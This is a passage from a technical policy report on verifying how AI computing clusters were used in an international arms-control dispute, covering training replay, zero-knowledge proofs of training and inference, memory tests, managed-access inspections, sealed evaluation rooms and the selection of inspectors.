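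Even with exact methods, a mismatch does not prove cheating. Cankaya lists a flipped bit, a fault in the checking software and wrong settings in the record among the possible causes. He wants the two sides to test the system beforehand so they know which false alarms to expect. Without those tests, a guilty state could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, and the other side might not believe an innocent state that reported a real one.

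### The cost of replaying 1%

Suppose the verifier wants to re-run 1% of a training run of 10^24 FLOP, which is 10^22 FLOP. It has a neutral cluster of 1,000 chips like the H100, each working at 40% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. The replay takes

10^22 / (1,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 25,000 seconds,

or about seven hours. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, this costs about $14,000, compared with $1.4 million for the whole run. The figures leave out the time for loading checkpoints and any loss of speed from making the calculations repeatable. If repeatable calculations ran at half speed, the replay would take 14 hours and cost $28,000. Buying the cluster would be far more expensive, at about $30 million for the chips alone if each costs $30,000, but it could serve many checks.

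The value of this replay depends on how finely the developer divided the record. If the run has only 100 segments, 1% of it is a single segment, and a falsification that affects five segments would probably go unnoticed. With 10,000 shorter segments, the verifier could re-run 100 of them for the same money, but the developer would have to store more checkpoints. Each checkpoint has to include the weights and the running averages that the training software uses to adjust them. This typically takes 14 bytes per weight, so each checkpoint of a model with 20 billion weights takes up 280 gigabytes.

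| Checkpoints kept | Storage | Segments in a 1% replay | Chance of finding a false segment if 5% are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 28 terabytes | 1 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 280 terabytes | 10 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 2,800 terabytes | 100 | 99% |

At the hard-drive price quoted earlier, the largest of these archives would cost about €50,000, a few per cent of the cost of the run. A much larger model would need terabytes for each checkpoint, but its training would also cost far more. Storage therefore seems manageable if the developer plans for it.

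Nguyen and colleagues cut the storage needed for replay by a factor of 5 to 17. In their method, after each pass through the data, the developer hashes the checkpoints, a random draw selects the segments to check, and the developer deletes the others. This method would suit routine checks better than accusations, because a rival that raised new doubts a year later could not ask for another sample.

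The random draw would usually miss a falsification that affected only one or two of 10,000 segments. Choi and colleagues therefore apply their tests that need little computation to all segments and add any that look unusual to the list for re-running. They also suggest a way to use a smaller neutral cluster. The developer would repeat a chosen segment on its own chips, saving checkpoints at much shorter intervals, and the verifier would re-run only one of the short pieces. If the developer divided the segment into 100 pieces, ten chips could re-run one in about four minutes.

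### Replaying inference

The accused state in the main example says that its chips were mostly answering customers' questions, so it has to back up its claims about inference as well as training. Baker and colleagues extend replay to this case. The verifier picks questions at random, runs them through the declared model again and compares the new answers with the recorded ones. Many AI services choose each word partly at random, so the owner also has to store the random seed and settings used for each question.

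Inference is easier to repeat than training in one respect, because the weights stay the same and errors do not build up in them over weeks. But a tiny rounding difference can change one word of an answer, which can then change everything after it. Baker and colleagues think the owner can control this randomness with little overhead. Checking a sample also takes little computing. The verifier could re-run the 228 chip-hours from the earlier example in about 14 hours, using 16 chips as fast as the originals.

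The verifier must also be able to trust the re-run. Cankaya proposes giving a powerful but untrusted computer the question and the model but withholding the recorded answer, so that the computer cannot simply copy it. A small, simple device that the verifier trusts would hold the recorded answer and compare it with the computer's result.

Matching answers may not be enough for compute accounting, which depends on how much work the chips did. Baker and colleagues point out that someone might predict a model's answers with less computation than the model uses. They suggest that the verifier also check intermediate results from inside the model. It should also look for near-identical declared jobs and for code whose results nobody uses, since an owner with something to hide would want its lawful work to look larger than it was.

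For reinforcement learning, the verifier could in principle use both kinds of replay, re-running some of the model's attempts as inference and some of the updates as training. The developer could not fix the data order in advance, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the model generated the data instead.

### What a valid transcript leaves open

A state that passes all these checks has good evidence that a particular run produced a particular model. The evidence is strongest if the seed fits the data, the replayed segments match and the last checkpoint is the model now in use. But the checks do not rule out that the state trained a second model. Shavit acknowledges this limit when he encourages companies to publish hashes of their transcripts voluntarily.

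The declared run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP would have occupied the 10,000-chip site for about 56 hours at 40% of peak, less than 4% of the 60 days. Even a perfect transcript would leave the rest of that time unexplained, so the compute accounting has to cover the run along with the inference and everything else. A complete account would also make the transcript more credible, because forging a convincing record may take a great deal of computing, and there would be no unaccounted chip time in which to do it.

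Shavit's scheme would use the hashes on the chips and a register of who owns which chip to close the gap. However, even an honest developer would need a transcript for every training job, including the failed and abandoned ones, because an inspector cannot tell from a hash whether it came from a huge run or a student's experiment. A laboratory may run thousands of small experiments for each model it releases. If it deleted some of their records, it might be unable to explain a hash from a harmless job.

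A state may still be able to answer an accusation about a run that took place before these rules existed, since developers routinely save checkpoints of large runs to recover from breakdowns. Choi and colleagues could test the Pythia models without having taken part in the training, because EleutherAI had published the checkpoints and the data order. A state that had kept both could offer the same test, but without an early hash the rival could question when the files were made.

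It is also unclear how much passing a test should reduce a rival's suspicion, because nobody has measured how often a determined government could deceive the tests. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some tests secret, so a cheater must commit to its record without knowing what they will look for. That should deter cheating, but it could leave an innocent state unable to contest a failure on a test it had never seen.

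Replay helps least with the classified simulations. They produce no model, so there is no training transcript to show. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell from a chip whether it was training a model or doing other scientific work. He concluded that some chips would have to stay outside the system for now, and that the system's guarantee would cover only the others. In the imagined case, the simulations used enough chip time for about four banned runs, so exempting them would leave the accusation unresolved.

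Baker and colleagues see a technical solution. Like a training run, a long physics simulation saves its state at intervals, so a verifier could check it the same way, by re-running the work between two saved states. But the owner would have to load the simulation program and its data into a cluster that the rival helped to build. A company modelling the weather might accept this, but a weapons laboratory would probably refuse, even if the replay would prove its government innocent.

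## Zero-knowledge proofs about workloads

Replay requires the owner to load its secrets into a cluster that both sides trust. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would remove the need for that cluster. The accused state would compute the proof on its own chips and send it to the verifier, who could check it quickly. Researchers have made this work for small pieces of AI training, but producing the proof can take thousands of times as long as the training it covers.

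### How a proof can reveal nothing else

Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Ben, who is colour-blind, doubts that they differ. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, Anna could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be 1 in 2^20, about one in a million. Her 20 correct answers therefore convince Ben that the balls differ, although he still doesn't know which one is red.

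Anna's demonstration has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

- Completeness: an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Anna can see the colours, so she always answers correctly.
- Soundness: a dishonest prover has almost no chance of getting a false statement accepted. Ben can make that chance as small as he likes by adding rounds.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

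Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge only if someone who doesn't know the prover's secret could produce a record that looks just like the real exchange. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states this test formally. Ben could produce such a record by writing down his own coin tosses and filling in the right answers, so the real record cannot have taught him anything more.

Ben's record would not convince anyone else, because he might have made it up. An accused state will usually want to convince other governments as well as its accuser. Liao and colleagues therefore replace the verifier's random choices with a hash of everything the prover has committed to so far. The prover can't choose what the hash will be, so anyone can check the finished proof later.

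A state should also check that a proof system sold as "zero-knowledge" actually hides secret information. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that people in the cryptocurrency world often use the term for proofs that are merely short. A short proof is convenient for the verifier but may not protect the owner's secrets.

### Turning a computation into algebra

To prove something about training, the owner, or prover, first writes the computation as a large set of equations between whole numbers. Training is mostly matrix multiplication, and each entry in the resulting matrix is a sum of products. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check such sums in relatively few rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number, and the prover's answer halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. For functions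 that are not simple sums and products, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct pairs. Commitments prevent the prover from changing any of the numbers during the proof.

A zero-knowledge proof gives much more certainty than a statistical check. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calculates about 127 bits of security for its system, so forging a proof is roughly as hard as guessing 127 coin tosses in a row. But this holds only if the software implements the mathematics correctly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested a modified version of one research program and found that the proof still passed after a change to the model's weights. Rival states would need to examine the proving software as closely as they would a hardware device.

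### What the owner would prove about training

For a training run, the owner would give the verifier hashes of the starting and final weights, a commitment to the data, and a description of the procedure, including the number of steps. The owner would then prove that applying this procedure to the committed data turns the starting weights into the final weights.

The proof is useful under a FLOP limit because it covers the number of training steps. The declared run trained a model with 20 billion weights on 6.7 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.7 million steps at 4 million tokens a step. A valid proof would establish that this many steps, about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in all, were enough to produce the model. As with replay, the owner would also have to show that the starting weights were random.

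Proofs of training keep the data and the weights secret. However, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) states that they do not hide the training procedure, often a trade secret, because the verifier's checking program essentially contains it. The accused state would thus give up one of the secrets it wanted to keep. The weapons laboratory could likewise use such a proof to hide the inputs to its simulations, but it would have to disclose the simulation program, which may be more sensitive.

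Number formats cause another problem, because AI chips train models with rounded decimal numbers and the proofs use whole numbers. Xia and colleagues explain that developers today convert a finished model to whole numbers and recompute its work for the proof. If an owner did this for an old training run, the proof would cover a slightly different computation. The owner would have to ask for small differences to be allowed, as in replay, or repeat the run in a format suited to proofs.

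### Verifiable fine-tuning, stage by stage

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete system for a smaller task, fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, usually for a particular purpose. The system uses LoRA, a common shortcut that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices called adapters. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical adapter has about 131,000 weights, less than 1% as many as the matrix, so there is far less to update and prove.

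The system works in five stages:

1. Commit. Before training, the developer hashes every training example together with notes on its source, licence and preparation, and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. It also fixes the starting model and all the settings.
2. Sample. A fixed rule selects the examples for each step. In the public version, the selection follows from a shared seed, so the verifier can repeat it. In the private version, the developer hides which examples it used but proves that they all belong to the committed set.
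3. Prove each update. The developer proves that it calculated the model's error, the correction and the new adapter weights as declared. Each proof contains a hash of the model before the step and another of the model after it. The proofs therefore form a chain, and a missing step would leave a gap.
4. Combine. The developer merges the proofs, first within each pass through the data and then across the whole run, until a single proof remains. This final proof also establishes that all the earlier ones were valid.
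5. Verify. The verifier checks the final proof against the starting model, the settings and the commitment to the data.

Proving one step takes 17 to 31 seconds, so proving the steps of a 1,000-step fine-tuning run one after another would take the developer five to nine hours. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, and the verifier can check it in under 0.2 seconds. The approximations raise the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2 to 3%.

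The system can also prove that a training run kept to quotas for different kinds of data. Parties to an agreement that bans training on certain biological sequences could set the quota for those sequences at zero. But the proof relies on the developer's own labels, so it would show only that no example labelled as a banned sequence had entered the training. Somebody would still have to confirm that the labels were accurate.

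### What the proofs cost

The table compares this system with others. Liang and colleagues report the figures for Kaizen, a 2024 system for image-recognition networks. Their own system proves how well a finished model performs on a test, but not how the developer trained it.

| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Proving time | Checking time | Data sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
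| Kaizen | one training step | 10 million | 882 s | 0.13 s | 1.6 MB |
| Liao and colleagues | one adapter step on one example | 3 billion | 122 s | 1.9 s | 136 MB of commitments |
| Liao and colleagues | one adapter step on one example | 13 billion | 249 s | 3.7 s | 233 MB of commitments |
| Akgül and colleagues | one adapter step (checking time and size are for the combined proof) | not reported | 17–31 s | under 0.2 s | 4–6 MB |
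| Liang and colleagues | test result on 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s | under 0.5 s | 17–20 MB |

These figures come from different hardware and different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Some also leave out part of the time required. Liao and colleagues needed another 156 to 554 seconds to produce the commitments. Liang and colleagues added up timings for separate operations rather than timing one complete proof.

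Xia and colleagues reran Liao and colleagues' program on a model with 7 billion weights. Proving one step took 38 seconds for a text of 64 tokens and 253 seconds for 2,048 tokens. Proving took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the step itself. Checking the proof took 12 to 40 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds in the original paper.

Proofs are slow partly because AI chips are built for 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, whereas many proofs use numbers of about 256 bits. The prover also has to commit to every intermediate result, and these far outnumber the model's weights. Memory may be a tighter limit than time. A proof for a 13-billion-weight model with 2,048 tokens needed too much memory for a 40-gigabyte chip, though it ran on one with 80 gigabytes.

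### How far this is from a frontier run

In the imagined case, the declared run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP took the 10,000-chip site about 56 hours. If proving the run took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long, it would occupy the whole site for 32 to 70 years.

That ratio may overstate the problem, because it depends on which ordinary computation the researchers timed for comparison. A more generous estimate uses the proving time alone. The run's 6.7 trillion tokens make about 3.3 billion texts of 2,048 tokens. If each text takes 253 seconds to prove, 10,000 chips could prove them all in 2.6 years. This estimate assumes that the model is about a third of its real size and that training updates only adapters.

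Developers seldom publish the size of their largest runs, but outside estimates put them above 10^26 FLOP. The imagined site would need about 290 days to complete a run of that size and somewhere between 300 and 9,000 years to prove it. In 2026, proofs would therefore have to become several hundred to ten thousand times faster to prove a frontier run in the time the run itself takes. These figures support Liang and colleagues' judgment that a proof of the full training process is "prohibitively expensive" for models of this kind.

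### Proving only a sample

Xia and colleagues describe an approach in which the owner commits to its intermediate results as it runs the workload and later proves only the parts that the verifier picks at random. The zero-knowledge proof then replaces the neutral cluster used in a replay.

This greatly reduces the time needed for the proof. Suppose the verifier picks 228 of the 1.7 million steps in the declared run, the same number as in the earlier sampling example. The site ran that many steps in less than half a minute. Even with the higher slowdowns, it could prove them in one and a half to three and a half days, which a state might well accept to answer a serious accusation.

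Keeping the necessary records is harder. Xia and colleagues cite a system that stores intermediate results during fine-tuning so that trusted hardware can later recompute a sample of them. It slows training by 11 to 36%, and for a 14-billion-weight model it stores at least 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples. For 3.3 billion examples, that would be about 290,000 terabytes, which would cost around €5 million to store at the hard-drive price used earlier. The run itself cost little more than $1 million. The owner could instead keep a hash for every step and rebuild the rest from occasional checkpoints, but only if its training software gives exactly the same result every time.

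Samples of inference may be easier to prove than samples of training because the weights do not change. Attestable, which develops such proofs, says it can prove 53 tokens a second on one H100 for a model with 31 billion weights, although no independent reviewer has confirmed this. The sample described earlier covered 228 chip-hours of inference, with each chip producing at most 2,000 tokens a second. At Attestable's speed, 100 chips could prove the whole sample in under four days. An older system, zkLLM, took about 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. At that speed, the same number of chips would need more than ten weeks. Smaller samples, such as single minutes of a chip's work, would be much quicker to prove.

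### What the other chips were doing

Like replay, these proofs can cover only the computation that the owner committed to, no matter how efficient they become. The state could prove every step of its declared run and every answer it gave to a customer, but the rival could still suspect that other chips had trained a forbidden model at the same time.

The site claim therefore still depends on compute accounting. The proofs could make this accounting more reliable by confirming what each declared job did, but proving that an answer is correct doesn't always prove that the expected amount of work was done. Xia and colleagues cite research by Gong, Liu and Li showing that someone can choose a large model's weights so that the computation shrinks to that of a much smaller model. The proof remains valid because it establishes only that the answer follows from those weights. If the verifier credited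 the owner with the large model's work, the owner could use the unspent compute for something else.

The system by Liang and colleagues lets a developer prove how well a finished model performs. The developer commits to a model before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it cannot prepare the model for them. This is good evidence when the developer wants to show that its model does well. But an accused state may want to show that its model lacks some dangerous ability, and it could do so by committing to a weaker model. The verifier would first have to establish that the committed model was the best one the state had.

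Some researchers who want to use these proofs for the largest training runs also rely on equipment outside the chips. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang published a research agenda for this in June 2026. According to Xia and colleagues, the agenda calls for devices that monitor traffic between a cluster's machines, and for commitments made during training. One of its open problems is how to build taps fast enough to monitor this traffic. The accused state would again depend on devices that both sides have to trust.

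### Can software show that a chip did little else?

*Notes on software based compute usage verification*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong in December 2025, examines whether software alone could fill this gap. The scenario is a pause in AI development during which owners may still use their chips to run approved models. The question is whether an owner could use cryptography to prove that a chip was doing very little besides the permitted job.

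The basic idea is to leave too little memory free for a large secret computation. The verifier has the owner fill the chip's memory with specified data and keeps asking questions about it. An owner who had cleared a substantial part of the memory for other work would have to recreate the missing data before answering, and would answer too late. The notes sketch a proof, in a simplified model of a chip, that this works when the permitted job is to do nothing.

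On a real computer, the owner could move the data to a disk, or have an ordinary processor answer the questions while the AI chip did something else. The notes suggest that the disk problem may be solvable but call the processor problem "fairly dicey". They also leave out the links between chips, which matter a great deal for large training runs.

For a chip doing useful work, the notes propose combining the permitted program with the memory test and obfuscating the result, which means scrambling it so that the owner cannot separate the two. Known obfuscation methods would slow the computation enormously, and the security of the scheme is still a conjecture. The notes warn that they probably contain major errors.

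They also doubt that the problem is worth solving, because simpler arrangements exist. The two governments could, for instance, put the chips in a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would jointly set up each chip to run an approved model. If the chips aren't allowed to run anything, inspectors can check that they are off.

Timing is the greater obstacle for an accused state. The memory test works only while the verifier is asking questions, so it can't show what a chip was doing two months earlier. A state could use the test to reassure a rival about the future, or run it continuously in case of a later accusation. It wouldn't help in the imagined case, where nobody had tested the chips during the 60 days.

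### How soon the proofs might be practical

Researchers who build these systems tend to be optimistic. Akgül and colleagues consider verifiable fine-tuning feasible today for real projects that train adapters. Liang and colleagues see their results as a step towards practical audits of finished models. Progress has been fast. *zkDL* (2023) presented a system that could prove a training step in under a second for a network with 10 million weights, and reported that no earlier system was known to handle networks with millions of weights. Two years later, Liao and colleagues proved a step for a model 1,300 times as large, although the step changed only its adapters.

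Special hardware could make proofs much faster, but the gains so far are hard to interpret. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 designs for faster proving and found that only three had been tried on machine learning, all with image-recognition networks rather than language models. Speeding up one part of a proof often shifts the delay to another. One design made sumcheck, a part of the proof, about eight times faster, but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. When Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM's software, some helped and others hurt, and proving time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

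The first improvements in zero-knowledge proving will probably come from better software on existing chips, followed by number formats that suit both AI and proofs. AI chips might eventually include circuits for proving. A state that hopes to use such proofs would probably have to choose its number formats and start making commitments years before anyone accuses it.

In the online discussion of Cankaya's overview, one commenter recommends verifying inference first and relying on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. The overhead of generating proofs supports that order, since an owner could already prove small samples of inference, but fully proving a frontier training run is currently infeasible.

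Even cheap and instant proofs would leave open the question Daley raised, of how much hidden computing governments are willing to risk.

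## Letting inspectors check without letting them learn

Cryptographic proofs cannot yet cover all the work done at a site, so for now a person or machine has to look at what the accused state wants to hide. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why this is dangerous for the state. An agreement needs enough monitoring to assure each side that the other complies, but the same monitoring can show a rival where a state's forces are weak, which would help the rival in a war.

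The two sides can make a deal only if the verifier needs no more access than the inspected state can safely grant. Coe and Vaynman present evidence that this trade-off between verification and security undermined arms control between the great powers before the Second World War, between the superpowers during the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991. They estimate that these three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

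Daley draws on their work and adds that the problem is worst when lawful and forbidden activities share a building and a rival cannot learn enough from outside it. The imagined site meets both conditions. The rival knows where the building is, but not which of the 10,000 chips serve the weapons laboratory, which power line feeds them or how long the laboratory could work without them. If it learned this, it could decide what to bomb or sabotage.

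An innocent state therefore needs an inspection that can show the accusation is false while revealing little else. Arms control offers two models, and researchers have begun to design a third for computers.

### Shrouds, closed doors and random rooms

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections of ordinary factories and military bases as well as suspected weapons plants. The Italian research institute IAI reported a widely shared concern that it could put more confidential information at risk than any earlier arms control treaty. Part X of the convention's Verification Annex therefore provides for managed access, under which the inspected state admits the inspectors but may shield things that have nothing to do with the accusation. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a bulletin for American companies, lists what the hosts may do:

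- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment with shrouds
- log off computers and turn off devices that display data
- limit the analysis of samples to whether certain listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present
- ask the inspectors to pick a set number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms inside a sensitive building
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

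If the state gives less than full access, Part X requires it to make every reasonable effort to offer another way of clarifying the concern. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

These rules soon attracted interest outside chemistry. *Advancing the Law of Weapons Control* (Gualtieri, Kellman and colleagues, 1995) examined a recommendation by the IAEA's expert advisers that nuclear inspections borrow from Part X, including managed access. The agency's 1997 model for stronger inspection agreements included managed access. There is less evidence of how well it works in a real dispute under the chemical convention, because when the bureau published its bulletin, nobody had requested a challenge inspection, the kind that follows an accusation.

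At the imagined site, managed access would let inspectors count the chips, follow the cables and confirm that no hall is missing from the owner's plan. Shrouds could hide the labels on the racks that serve the weapons laboratory. However, inspectors would learn much less by looking from the doorway than they would in a chemical plant, where the size of a tank or the presence of a ventilation system can rule out some uses, because a rack of chips looks the same whatever it has been computing. Logging off the computers would protect the secrets but also hide most of what the inspectors came to examine.

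The convention's precautions against smuggling would also fail for AI. At an undeclared site, up to 108 hours may pass between the inspectors' arrival in the country and the start of the inspection. Meanwhile, the hosts and then the inspectors monitor vehicles leaving the site, but nobody may search the people who leave or their private cars. That compromise is sensible for chemical reactors, but it would not stop an employee from carrying a model out on a small drive.

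Two of the measures carry over well. Inspectors could choose chip-hours at random, as they may now choose rooms. This would expose only a small part of the work. The limit on sample analysis could be applied with an instrument that reports only whether training is present.

### Comparing warheads without seeing inside

Nuclear inspectors have used such narrow instruments for decades. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives an example from the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from outside. They carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

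Confirming that an object is a real warhead requires a more detailed measurement, which may reveal its design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that measures the warhead, analyses the result internally and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. Cankaya cites two American examples. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, while TRIS used custom hardware to analyse a compressed version of the warhead's radiation spectrum.

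Both sides have to trust the box. The host fears that it stores the secret measurement, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to always show a pass.

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way around this in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). Their method never records the secret measurement, so the host has nothing to hide from the inspector. It compares a suspect warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one the inspector has picked at random from a deployed missile:

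1. Both sides agree on a total, say 1,000, that every detector should show at the end.
2. The host secretly gives each detector a starting count. If it expects 300 neutrons to pass through the warhead at one point, it starts that detector at about 700. If it expects 800 at another point, it starts that detector at about 200.
3. The host prepares two such sets of detectors. The inspector decides at random which set to use with the reference and which with the suspect warhead.
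4. A neutron beam passes through each object and adds to the counts.
5. If the objects are the same, all the detectors end up at about 1,000, and the inspector sees only a uniform result.

Random variation in the counts does not give the secret away either. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. If the starting count has an average of 1,000 − m and the beam adds an average of m, the total is again a Poisson count, with an average of

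(1,000 − m) + m = 1,000.

The value of m, which depends on the warhead's design, has disappeared. Readings at every point typically differ from 1,000 by about 32 (the square root of 1,000).

A host could try to pass off a fake warhead by preparing one set of detectors to match it. But there is a 50% chance that the inspector would use that set with the real warhead, which would make the readings uneven. Over five independent rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection falls to 1 in 32, or about 3%.

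Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico published an experimental test in 2016. They used patterns of metal cubes instead of warheads, and detectors in which neutrons produce visible bubbles, so the comparison required no electronics. The system could confirm that two patterns matched without showing what they were, and it revealed differences when they didn't. This is good evidence that the principle works, but weaker evidence about real warheads, which are more complicated and which military crews would have to position precisely. A genuine warhead placed slightly out of line could produce an uneven reading that might reveal something about its design.

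The comparison requires a genuine reference, which is hard to find for a computation. Warheads of the same type should be almost identical, but a weapons laboratory runs different simulations every week. The owner could record examples of its simulations under observation to use as references, but the rival could question whether they were typical.

### A sealed room with three computers

Cankaya's design adapts the information barrier to computing, but it does not require a single box that both sides trust. The accused state sets up an isolated room inside its own data centre. The room contains at least three small clusters with different hardware and software: one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They receive the same evidence and must agree before anything leaves:

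1. The verifier sends in the hashes of the records it wants to examine through a link that carries light only one way. The owner watches the link to make sure that nothing comes back.
2. The owner supplies the stored records behind those hashes. Optical splitters give every cluster the same copy.
3. Each cluster checks the records against the hashes, repeats the recorded work and applies the test that the two sides have agreed on.
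4. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they disagree, no verdict leaves the room and the disagreement itself leads to an investigation.
5. An agreed verdict leaves through the owner's equipment, with the same safeguards against hidden signals as the hashes from a network tap. Both sides can see exactly what went out.

The verdict should be very short, because a long report would offer more places to hide information. If the work passes, Cankaya suggests releasing only the hashes that the clusters examined.

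The main weakness is that a computer built by the rival reads the accused state's secrets. The owner relies on that computer being unable to pass them on. Cankaya's design can tolerate a small amount of secret communication from the owner's ordinary servers, because it would be of little use for running a hidden AI business. But Cankaya warns that a leak of even fewer than ten bits from the evaluation room could matter. The room may need only three server racks, so it should be much easier to shield and guard than a whole data centre. However, every monitored site would need a room, and every room is another place where the protection could fail. A shared room would be easier to guard, but the owner would have to send its secrets there.

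Requiring the clusters to agree would also let a hostile verifier deny an innocent state a clean verdict by making its own cluster return a different result. With only two clusters, outsiders could not tell which one was wrong. A third would at least show which one differed from the other two, if both governments still trusted its supplier.

Nobody has built the full system. *If you can't trust then verify*, an online essay that calls the approach the "Glass Perimeter", describes the remaining work as mostly engineering with existing technologies. That seems optimistic for the evaluation room, because Cankaya still lists open questions about how to install the clusters, power them and enter data without creating a new way for information to escape.

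### What the classified work has to answer

In the imagined case, the weapons simulations took a fifth of the site's chip-hours, enough for about four banned runs. To clear this part of the site, the room would have to answer three questions:

- Do the records that the owner supplied match the hashes it sent at the time?
- Was this training?
- Did the work really need the chip-hours that the owner claims for it?

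It would not have to report what the laboratory simulated, which programs it used, whether the results were good or which military office requested them. The exact times the work ran could also stay secret.

Even the question "was this training?" needs careful wording. Scientists sometimes train a small neural network to replace a slow part of a simulation, so an honest answer might be yes for work that no agreement forbids. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a better question would be whether the classified work included any AI training above 10^22 FLOP, the level at which runs need approval. The compute used by connected jobs would have to be added together, so that nobody could stay under the threshold by splitting a large run into small ones.

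A narrow question is also easier to answer reliably. Cankaya would let AI models inside the room act as inspectors for questions that require judgement, such as whether somebody used a chatbot for a forbidden purpose. In the discussion under *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, one reader objects that such inspectors raise false alarms, and that a cheater could hide among those false alarms. Distinguishing training from a physics simulation should need less judgement, though a cheater would still try to disguise training as a simulation.

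The room's computers would need to check only a small part of the classified work. If the owner had hidden a banned run (480 chips for 60 days, at 40% of peak speed) among the 2,000 chips assigned to simulations, it would make up 24% of their time. Seventeen randomly chosen chip-hours would then have a 99% chance of including some of the training, because 0.76^17 is about 0.9%. If the verifier assumed that the run had reached peak speed, and so used fewer chip-hours, it would need to sample 46. The classified work comprises 2.88 million chip-hours, so even the larger sample would expose less than one part in 60,000 of it to the room's computers. This assumes that the computers recognise training in every sampled chip-hour that contains it. However, a single hour may contain the whole simulation program, so even a small sample could expose it to them.

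A laboratory that won't put its program on a rival's computer could offer a physical measurement instead. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, placed a coil around the supply cable of a GPU, the type of chip used for AI, and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, running inference or training. Kimpson then trained a detection program on the current from permitted work, here idling and inference, to flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways.

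This is encouraging evidence that an outside sensor can detect training, but much weaker evidence that one could clear a weapons simulation. When Kimpson left idling out of the examples, the program raised an alarm during 99.97% of the idle time. It would probably raise alarms during simulations too unless the owner supplied recordings of them, and the experiment did not test whether the program could tell simulations from training once it had those recordings. The current might also reveal when the laboratory was busy, so the recordings should go into the sealed room and only the verdict should come out. Like taps, the sensors would have to be in place before the alleged run.

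The compute accounting can reveal a secret even if nothing leaks from the room. If the verifier knows that the site was fully occupied and that inference and declared training took 80% of its time, it can work out that the weapons laboratory used the other 20%. Keeping this figure secret would require doing the accounting for the whole site inside the room and releasing only one finding, for instance that less than 3% of the work remained unexplained.

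### Choosing experts whom both sides accept

People would still have to build the room, guard it and investigate when its computers gave conflicting results. Some states might also trust a few carefully chosen experts more than a rival's machine. The accused state would want experts who keep its secrets, and the accuser would want experts who are hard to fool and free to report what they find.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* offer a procedure for approving inspectors. The treaty's secretariat sends every member the names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications of proposed inspectors, and each member accepts or rejects each person. A member may reject somebody in advance, but it cannot remove anyone from the team once it has received notice of an inspection. Without this limit, a guilty state could keep rejecting inspectors until only friendly or inexperienced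 ones remained. The convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* also bars citizens of the accusing and accused states from the team. The accuser can ask to send an observer, but the observer is not bound by the convention's confidentiality rules, so the host decides how much of the site the observer sees.

In a dispute between the United States and China, the nationality rule would exclude many of the people who have run very large AI training jobs. Experts from other countries may have worked for American or Chinese companies, and Beijing might not regard a citizen of an American ally as neutral. *Who Watches?*, which Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues produced in a short research programme in April 2026, found that arms control between adversaries relied disproportionately on inspectors from international institutions. It recommends starting with governments' oversight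 of AI laboratories and building such an institution for AI over time.

Security clearance is an even bigger obstacle for the weapons simulations. The accused state could clear its own citizens, but the rival would not trust them. It could hardly show the program to a Swiss or Brazilian expert either, since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons. People from another nuclear power could legally see more, but that power may be a rival too. The sealed room or an outside measurement is therefore more realistic for nuclear weapons work.

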